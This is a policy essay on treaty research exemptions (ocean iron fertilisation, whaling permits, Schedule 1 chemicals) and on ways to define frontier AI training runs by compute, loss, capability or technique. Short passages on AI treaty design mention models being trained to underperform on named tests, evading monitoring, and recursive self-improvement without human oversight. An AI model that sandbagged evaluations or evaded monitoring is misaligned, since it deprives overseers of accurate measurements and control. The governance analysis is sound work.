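Harald Ginzky, of the German Environment Agency, and the ocean modeller Andreas Oschlies argued in 2024 that the Protocol's approach is a good model for research on other climate interventions, perhaps including methods that reflect sunlight. In their view, outdoor experiments can harm people who had no say in them, and governments should not leave the risks to scientists or companies alone. The two checks, on scientific quality and on environmental harm, would keep scarce money for useful experiments and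 make researchers publish failures. They also suggest public funders could apply the same standards through their grants. This would avoid the delays of ratification, since a funder can attach the conditions whether or not its government has accepted the 2013 amendment.

They can explain how the criteria should filter out a project like Haida Gwaii, but they can't cite a completed assessment of an iron experiment. Ginzky also has a professional stake, because the agency led the development of Germany's position in the negotiations.

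Güssow, Proelss and colleagues (2015), including Oschlies, called for an end to "the research taboo" in the subtitle of *Ocean iron fertilization*. Scholars can consistently support the Protocol's rules and regret the absence of experiments if something other than the rules is holding scientists back. Alexander Proelss, a lawyer in the group, had said in a 2009 statement published by GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre, that experiments were lawful as long as they were legitimate research. He thought the precautionary principle required governments to weigh the risks to the sea against the possible benefits for the climate.

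The framework does little of that weighing, which some lawyers consider a fault. Ginzky and Oschlies reply that the parties allow research so that governments can learn about benefits as well as risks. The debate continues, and Webb (2026), in *New National Academies of Sciences’ Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, takes the Academies' latest assessment as showing a need for governance reforms.

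The fall from thirteen experiments in seventeen years to none in the next seventeen is too large to attribute to chance, but the dates are not enough to identify the cause. The parties adopted their resolution in October 2008, the German ministries quarrelled publicly in January 2009, and the LOHAFEX team announced its weak result in March. Any of these could have discouraged the next experiment.

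Scientists also had less reason to repeat the old experiments, which had already shown that iron makes plankton grow. Finding out how much carbon stays in the deep sea required bigger experiments. Buesseler and colleagues write that the size of the earlier ones had been limited by how long research ships could stay at sea and, ultimately, by funding. With or without the London resolution, bigger experiments would have needed far more money, and the latest trial of the method had sent no extra carbon into the deep sea.

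Some scientists doubt that the trials are worth it. Alessandro Tagliabue of the University of Liverpool helped lead a modelling study which found that large-scale fertilisation could reduce the ocean's animal and plant life by 5 per cent by 2100, on top of a 15 per cent loss from warming. He told *Scientific American* that he had not seen ExOIS explain how its approach would store more carbon or do less damage. Buesseler replied that the loss would be small compared with the harm from unchecked warming. A funder who agreed with Tagliabue could turn down the trials for reasons unrelated to the London Protocol.

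The rules and the public opposition are harder to separate. *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026) argues that iron research lost ground because it lost public trust through a lack of oversight, although the science remained sound. It also describes the parties' restriction to research as a reaction to Haida Gwaii, but the parties had adopted that restriction four years before the release. In 2011, Schlacke and colleagues were already reviewing Canada's proposal for two new annexes, the structure the parties later adopted. The scandal may still have hastened the 2013 vote.

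Trust probably did matter, and the international texts gave opponents a powerful argument. Germany's environment ministry could object that LOHAFEX was incompatible with an international decision, which damages a publicly funded institute more than a complaint that its idea is unwise. A research council that watched the quarrel might well have decided to fund something less controversial, so the rules could have discouraged experiments that a government would have approved. There would be little record of this effect, because scientists who never applied could not be refused.

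There is one documented case of rules changing a research plan. Buesseler and colleagues say it would be premature to start in the Southern Ocean, despite its potential, partly because the Antarctic Treaty requires international consultation and partly because working somewhere so remote is expensive. The Antarctic Treaty is separate from the London Protocol, and the scientists moved their experiment rather than abandoning it.

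The London rule's largest effect has probably been on who can fund trials. Companies have financed trials of other marine methods by selling credits, while ExOIS has to rely on grants and gifts. Without the bar on economic gain, a company might have funded a large iron trial by now, though after Planktos and Haida Gwaii it might have struggled to find buyers for its credits.

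## How have research exemptions in other treaties held up?

The 1946 whaling convention also exempts scientific research, but it does not bar economic gain from that research. Japan used the exemption to kill thousands of whales after the convention's members had suspended commercial whaling. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make nerve agents for research, in limited quantities and under international inspection. No state is known to have built an arsenal under cover of that exemption.

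### Permits that each government writes for itself

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose members vote on catch limits. Under article VIII, any government may give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limit on numbers it thinks fit. Killing whales under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the catch limits. The crew must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds.

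A government has to show a proposed research whaling permit to the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing it. The committee can comment on the permit but can't block it, and when its members disagree, it generally doesn't adopt the majority's view.

In 1982 the IWC's members voted for a moratorium that set all commercial catch limits at zero. It did not bind governments that objected in time. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. Its fleet took 1,941 minke whales commercially in the Antarctic in the 1986–87 season and 273 under research permits the following season, according to the *List of catches since the moratorium came into place*. Iceland, which had not objected, killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2024, *End Commercial Whaling*).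 Norway kept its objection, so it could still whale commercially. It took a total of 289 whales under research permits, and none after 1994. Governments seem to have relied on the exemption mainly when they had no other legal way to keep whaling.

Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years under its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005, before the Scientific Committee had held its final review of the first. The new programme aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the whale populations, and improve the method for setting catch limits. Japan planned to kill 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10 per cent, about twice the earlier target. It also added annual targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

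| Season | Minke | Fin | Humpback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | 850 | 50 | 50 |
| 2005–06 | 856 | 10 | 0 |
| 2006–07 | 508 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007–08 | 551 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008–09 | 680 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–10 | 507 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010–11 | 171 | 2 | 0 |
| 2011–12 | 266 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012–13 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013–14 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

(The catches include whales that the crew shot but lost. In the first two seasons, Japan planned to take only ten fin whales a year and no humpbacks.)

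Over the nine seasons, the fleet caught about half the minke whales in the plan. Japan blamed a fire on its factory ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. It also said that the ship could not haul in larger fin whales, and that Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. Australia argued that Japan was catching fewer whales because people were buying less whale meat.

### The court's test of reasonableness

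Australia sued Japan in 2010, and the judges ruled on 31 March 2014. In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic*, they accepted that a government may refuse a permit or choose its conditions. But whether the whaling is for purposes of scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges therefore asked two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
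2. Is the killing *for purposes of* that research? It is if the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

JARPA II easily passed the first part because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The judges declined to define research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including a defined question, peer review and killing whales only when no other method would work, but the judges thought these described good research rather than what the treaty meant. The parties to the ocean treaties put similar requirements into their 2010 criteria, so a government challenging an iron experiment could cite an agreed text, which Australia could not do.

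JARPA II failed the second part. Japan's own calculations showed that the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer its questions, and the fleet caught almost none of either. As a result, the study of competition between species had samples from essentially one species. Japan still cited that study as its reason for doubling the minke target.

Japan also said that smaller catches could give useful results if the research ran longer or if Japan accepted less accuracy. This helped excuse the low catches, but it made the target of 850 harder to justify. Japan could not produce any study of whether non-lethal methods could have replaced some of the killing. One paper it cited called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

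After the fleet had killed about 3,600 whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. Japan replied that it was too early to judge the results, although the programme's first six-year phase had ended in 2011.

The judges held that a government may not pay for its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs. They did not treat the sale of meat as proof of commercial whaling, since article VIII allows it, and they did not require officials to have purely scientific motives. A senior Japanese fisheries official had said in 2012 that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat", but the judges did not decide the case on that statement.

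That rule would be useful for ocean fertilisation, which has no size limit. Suppose a team could answer its question by fertilising 1,000 square kilometres of water but asks to fertilise 10,000. A government could object to the extra area without proving that anyone secretly hoped to sell carbon credits.

Australia had also argued that IWC resolutions were agreements about what the treaty means, under the same article of the Vienna Convention that gives the 2008 ocean resolution its legal weight. The judges disagreed, partly because many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support. In those that passed by consensus, the IWC had only asked governments to consider non-lethal methods. Still, Japan accepted that it had to give these resolutions due regard, and its failure to analyse those methods counted against it. A London resolution on the newer marine techniques would likewise carry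 less weight if some parties voted against it.

The judges found by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside article VIII and that Japan had therefore broken the moratorium, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II. They did not forbid research whaling in general, but expected Japan to consider their reasoning before granting any future permits.

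### A smaller plan, then withdrawal

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, then proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, to take 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. In *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, the Fisheries Agency of Japan answered the court's criticisms one by one. The programme now had an end date, a review after six years and a backup plan for bad weather. The agency also said it had examined non-lethal methods and would try harder to publish.

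An IWC expert panel nevertheless found that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales. Japan then did more analysis. *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015), by Japan's fisheries agency and foreign ministry, reported that the committee saw "substantial progress" on several recommendations. Japan issued the permits before the review was complete. In a statement at the IWC's 2016 meeting, published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 36 governments said that the programme was not for purposes of scientific research and asked Japan to stop the killing, which they had no power to prevent.

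Going back to the court would also have been difficult. In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea" from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, as ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) explains. Japan's foreign ministry cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures for settling disputes.

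The fleet took between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. Japan's research plan was better after the judgment, and the new target was about 60 per cent below the old one, but these catches were larger than in any of the last four seasons of JARPA II.

In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention, after failing to persuade the IWC to allow commercial whaling (DW). The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, with whaling in Japan's own waters to resume the next day (Government of Japan, *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC*, 2020). Japan also stopped whaling in the Southern Ocean, which Australia welcomed (Payne and Ley, *Japan withdraws from the International Whaling Convention*, 2019). This ended a twelve-year research programme after four seasons. Withdrawal took away the legal basis for Japan's permits, but the timing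 suggests that Japan cared more about keeping a whaling industry than about finishing the research.

### Small amounts of nerve agent, under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and defines them largely by purpose, because many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. Its three schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. A chemical that isn't on any schedule is still illegal if someone makes it as a weapon. By contrast, an ocean technique that isn't listed in annex 4 is subject only to the Protocol's vague general test.

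Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Under Part VI of the Verification Annex, published in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states may make and use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. (Protective work includes testing gas masks and antidotes.) The types and amounts must be no more than those purposes justify. There are also fixed limits:

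| Place | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yes, mainly through the facilities below |
| One main "small-scale facility" | All four | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
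| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The main facility may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres or equipment set up for continuous production. Its vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. These limits make mass production difficult, and an inspector can check them by looking at the equipment as well as the records.

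A government must give the location and a technical description of a new declared facility at least 180 days before work starts there. Every year it reports what the facility made and what it expects the facility to make next. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. They concentrate on the quantities at the main facility, and at other facilities they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use.

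The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention exempted small laboratories from paperwork and inspections, even though 100 grams of VX could, in principle, kill thousands of people. These laboratories must still keep to the permitted purposes. The parties to the London Protocol, by contrast, require a full assessment for even the smallest experiment.

The parties have also changed rules that proved impractical. A state normally has to give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another country, but the parties waived the waiting period for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, when it is for medical or diagnostic use. Adding chemicals to the schedule is also fairly simple. After a 2018 attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent, the parties added agents of that type to Schedule 1, and the treaty's secretariat told governments that the existing declaration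 rules would apply to them (OPCW, 2020). The parties did not have to write a separate framework for each chemical, as the London Protocol's parties have been doing for each new ocean technique.

The treaty has not ended the use of chemical weapons. International investigators found that Syrian forces used them after Syria joined in 2013. But neither Syria's weapons nor the Novichok used in England is known to have come from a declared research facility. Routine inspections can show that a declared laboratory is keeping to its limits, but are much less useful for finding one that a government has hidden.

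### Whaling, chemicals and iron compared

| | Whaling | Schedule 1 chemicals | Ocean fertilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The whalers' own government | National governments, within limits in the treaty | National governments, using a shared framework |
| Cap on quantity | Only what that government chooses | 1 tonne per country, with lower limits for most facilities | None |
| International inspection | Article VIII requires none | Yes, except at small laboratories | None |
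| Sale of products | Allowed | Allowed for permitted purposes, with limits on exports | No gain directly from the experiment or its outcomes |

National governments give permission under all three treaties, so leaving the decision to them can't be the only reason the whaling exemption failed. Japan also chose how many whales to take, and nobody outside Japan could stop it without going to court. Australia sued and won, but only after the fleet had hunted under JARPA II for nine seasons.

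The ocean rule falls between the other two. A government has to apply agreed criteria, but no international inspectorate checks its decision. *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* works through how a domestic regulator might apply the criteria to the ExOIS trials. The main protection is the ban on economic gain, which is stricter than anything in the other two treaties. If the parties interpret that ban loosely, a company could fund a large experiment from what it expected to earn from the results, much as whale meat sales helped fund Japan's research.

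A ban on sales isn't always necessary. One of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 is also a cancer drug, and a company can sell it without undermining the treaty because the treaty controls its purpose and quantity. Quantity limits suit chemicals because a larger stock of nerve agent is more dangerous. Limits for iron would be harder to write because its effects depend on the site.

Two treaties are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially when the activities they regulate differ so much. Japan had whaling ships, crews and customers before it turned to research permits. Schedule 1 chemicals have "limited commercial uses", according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, so most governments gave up little by accepting the one-tonne cap. The chemical exemption may have held partly because few people stood to make money by abusing it. Japan's whaling does show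 that a research exemption can keep an industry going when the government that wants the activity also sets its scale and lets the operator sell the products.

Frontier AI is closer to whaling in this respect. Companies have already spent heavily on training equipment and sell the models they train, so they would have a strong reason to describe ordinary product development as research. Inspectors would also have to check data centres, where they could not weigh a stock of material as they can with chemicals.

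## How could an AI training run be defined as a listed activity?

A treaty annex that listed frontier training runs would need a definition that developers could apply before a run began. Drafters could define the runs by the compute they use, the capability of the models they produce, the developer's purpose or the training technique. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen compute, although their laws mostly impose duties on developers rather than prohibit training.

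### A new method under each kind of list

Suppose researchers find that a model improves greatly if it keeps adjusting its weights while customers use it, with no separate training run. This method would be lawful under a list of prohibited runs, like annex 4, until the parties added it, unless an existing entry already covered it, whereas under a reverse list it would be illegal until they listed it as permitted.

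A reverse list protects better against unforeseen activities, but it is hard to apply to AI training because training is so common. Few people dump waste at sea, and they need a ship to do it. A student who teaches a small network to read handwriting is carrying out a training run, and so is a bank that updates its fraud detector. The parties could not list every harmless kind of run, so even with a reverse list they would have to set a size threshold and exempt everything below it.

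A treaty could also combine the two by banning the largest runs outright, ignoring the smallest, and applying a reverse list to those in between. The list could have entries for weather forecasting, for example, or for fixing security flaws in an existing model.

### Compute thresholds in current laws

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can offer evidence that the model is less capable, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute.

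Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. An estimate within 30 per cent is acceptable. That margin does little harm when crossing the threshold brings extra duties. If crossing it were illegal, a developer could break the law despite making an honest estimate within the margin, for example by planning a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that finished at nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

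California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have restricted training. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

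In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, published a draft treaty that would go much further.

| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates text, speech, images or video | Normally counts as general-purpose, so the developer must document it and have a copyright policy |
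| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties |
| Treaty draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must declare the run beforehand and accept monitoring |
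| Treaty draft | Over 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or over 10²³ in post-training | Prohibited |

The treaty draft would also let officials exempt fields they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. For runs above the draft's ceiling, these exemptions would work rather like a reverse list.

A prohibition at the American threshold would miss much of the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, backslashN (2026) points to a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

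Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. He also said the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because of the higher threshold.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

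Take a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its pretraining uses

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is well above the EU threshold and about a third of California's. Now suppose that better data and algorithms triple efficiency each year, so that the same capability takes a third as much compute. After two years, an equally capable model would need

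3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3² = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than half the EU threshold. Developers could get under the threshold after about fourteen months.

Tripling is close to several published estimates, including three collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about threefold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because this last estimate is based on the price of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

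Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

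| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute for the same capability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the example model would still be just above the EU threshold after two years. But Patel and Han used only publicly known methods and at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, less than a three-millionth of the example's compute. Leading developers keep their best methods secret, so their rate could easily be higher.

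If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the treaty draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep developers from training the example model for a little over three years. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. This would keep the ceiling effective for longer, but it would require enforcing limits on research as well as on computers.

AI progress may have sped up in 2026. One way to measure it is pretraining loss, the average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens in a test text. Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. −ln(*p*) is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

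In November, OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

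Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI did not have to hold its compute constant, so the threefold rate can't simply be replaced with a figure seven times larger. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and may then have solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computers it already had. If so, much of the jump was a one-time gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the bend in the graph.

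Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, but a treaty should not depend on it. Even at the slower estimated rates, a fixed threshold would become obsolete within a few years.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and use

The calculation so far covers only pretraining. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, and the model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating them takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training on all of them would take another 1.2 × 10²⁵. The whole run then comes to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 44% more than pretraining alone.

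The amount of compute used in training doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Developers used more reinforcement learning on these models but also let them use more compute on each answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

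One response is the treaty draft's separate, lower limit for post-training. The reinforcement learning in the example would be 160 times that limit, even if another company had done the pretraining.

Distillation is harder to count. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion weights. There are at least three defensible totals:

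- 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the student
- 5.2 × 10²⁴ if the total includes the teacher's writing
- 4.1 × 10²⁵ if it also includes the teacher's own pretraining

Only the last is above the EU threshold. But if every model's total compute included the compute used to train the models it learned from, a hospital that adjusted a large public model to read its records would count as carrying out a frontier training run.

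The Commission tries to avoid this problem in its guidelines for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could modify it using slightly more compute than the EU's whole threshold and still not count as a provider by this test. The New York legislature's original 2025 bill instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

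A limit on training runs does not cover compute spent when someone uses the finished model. If the example model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a difficult problem, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny fraction of its training compute. A company could run a million such attempts and keep the best answer for under 10²³ FLOP. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss figures break from their earlier trend while broader capability measures do not. If METR is right, two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in what they can do when their users can afford long answers.

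Developers can also train the next model on the best of those answers. The compute that produced the answers then becomes training compute, perhaps for another company's run.

### Measured capability

States are worried about what models can do, so they might prefer to list training runs that produce a model above a certain level of capability. The EU's legal definition already works this way, with compute as a proxy for capability. However, a developer can test capability properly only once the model exists, and by then the developer has the weights that the prohibition was meant to prevent. Tests during training would help, but later training could still bring out abilities that those tests missed.

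The measurements are also imprecise. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and publishes an uncertainty range for each score. Suppose a treaty had set its limit at 155:

| Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |

Every range includes 155, so the regulator couldn't be sure which of these models had crossed the limit. A law that imposes duties can apply them to doubtful cases, but a prohibition that did the same would stop runs whose models might well have been below the limit.

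The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth gave models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A treaty that tested only programming and mathematics might miss a model that was unusually good at manipulating people. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests the treaty named.

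### Perplexity as a limit

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties. A developer can forecast it before training, measure it throughout the run, and could stop at an agreed value. Unlike FLOP, it also reflects improvements in data and algorithms.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing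 each one.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. They proposed an agreement among companies, but states could still use the measure in a treaty.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports these reasons in detail.

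The first is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between.

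Kaplan also argues that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler change to the training data or to how the developer splits text into tokens.

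Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, contributed to recent incidents.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki suggested using other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues note that he had already listed progress outside pretraining among the problems with his idea. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

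A treaty would need a common test of loss. OpenAI measures loss on private code, and two companies' figures aren't comparable if they divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could quite easily build a shared dataset. The body would have to keep the text secret, because a developer could lower its model's loss by training on it, and would have to replace the text if it leaked.

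Limits on loss and limits on compute also have different weaknesses. Under a compute limit, capability keeps rising as methods improve. A loss limit would hold back gains in pretraining, but developers could still discover better methods and leave them unused. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, because a company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because any delay gives people more time to prepare, but they would prefer a version that also limited research into better pretraining.

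### Purpose

The definition of ocean fertilisation depends on the operator's "principal intention". This test works fairly well for iron, because hardly anyone spreads tonnes of it at sea for any reason other than fertilisation. But a frontier AI developer usually aims to make a model that is good at almost everything, and the abilities that worry governments tend to come with that, whether or not the developer wants them. For example, a model that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

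Defining the activity by its purpose would work better for narrow training runs. States could prohibit training intended to help people make biological weapons, whatever the size of the run, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits making any toxic chemical as a weapon. They could use a reverse list to permit models built only to forecast weather or read medical scans. An inspector could check whether the training data matched the stated purpose.

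President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds based on both compute and the type of training data. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. This was easier to apply than a test of the developer's intention, because a regulator can more easily inspect the training data. Whether "research" could be a permitted purpose is a separate and harder question.

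### Technique

States could instead list a dangerous way of training, most obviously recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and a treaty entry could use nearly the same words.

Drafters would then have to specify how much AI involvement makes a training run a listed activity. An AI system might fix a bug in the training program, choose the data, invent a new algorithm or manage the whole project while a person approves the budget. Developers already use AI for many of these tasks, so an entry that covered any involvement would prohibit nearly every frontier run. If the entry covered only runs without human involvement, it might apply to none, because a company could always have a person give formal approval.

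Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures could support a threshold, but outsiders would find them hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined the first of these measures. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

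A waiting period is easier to define. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). An auditor could check that against dated records without deciding how much of the research a model had done. But two weeks is short, and the rule applies to the use of a finished model. It would delay the next training run without limiting its size.

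A definition based on technique is also the most likely to miss new methods, because developers have a commercial reason to look for unlisted ones.

### A possible entry

The best option is probably to combine compute and loss, and use capability tests as a backstop. An entry might cover a run if either of these is true:

1. It uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including every stage of training and the generation of training data.
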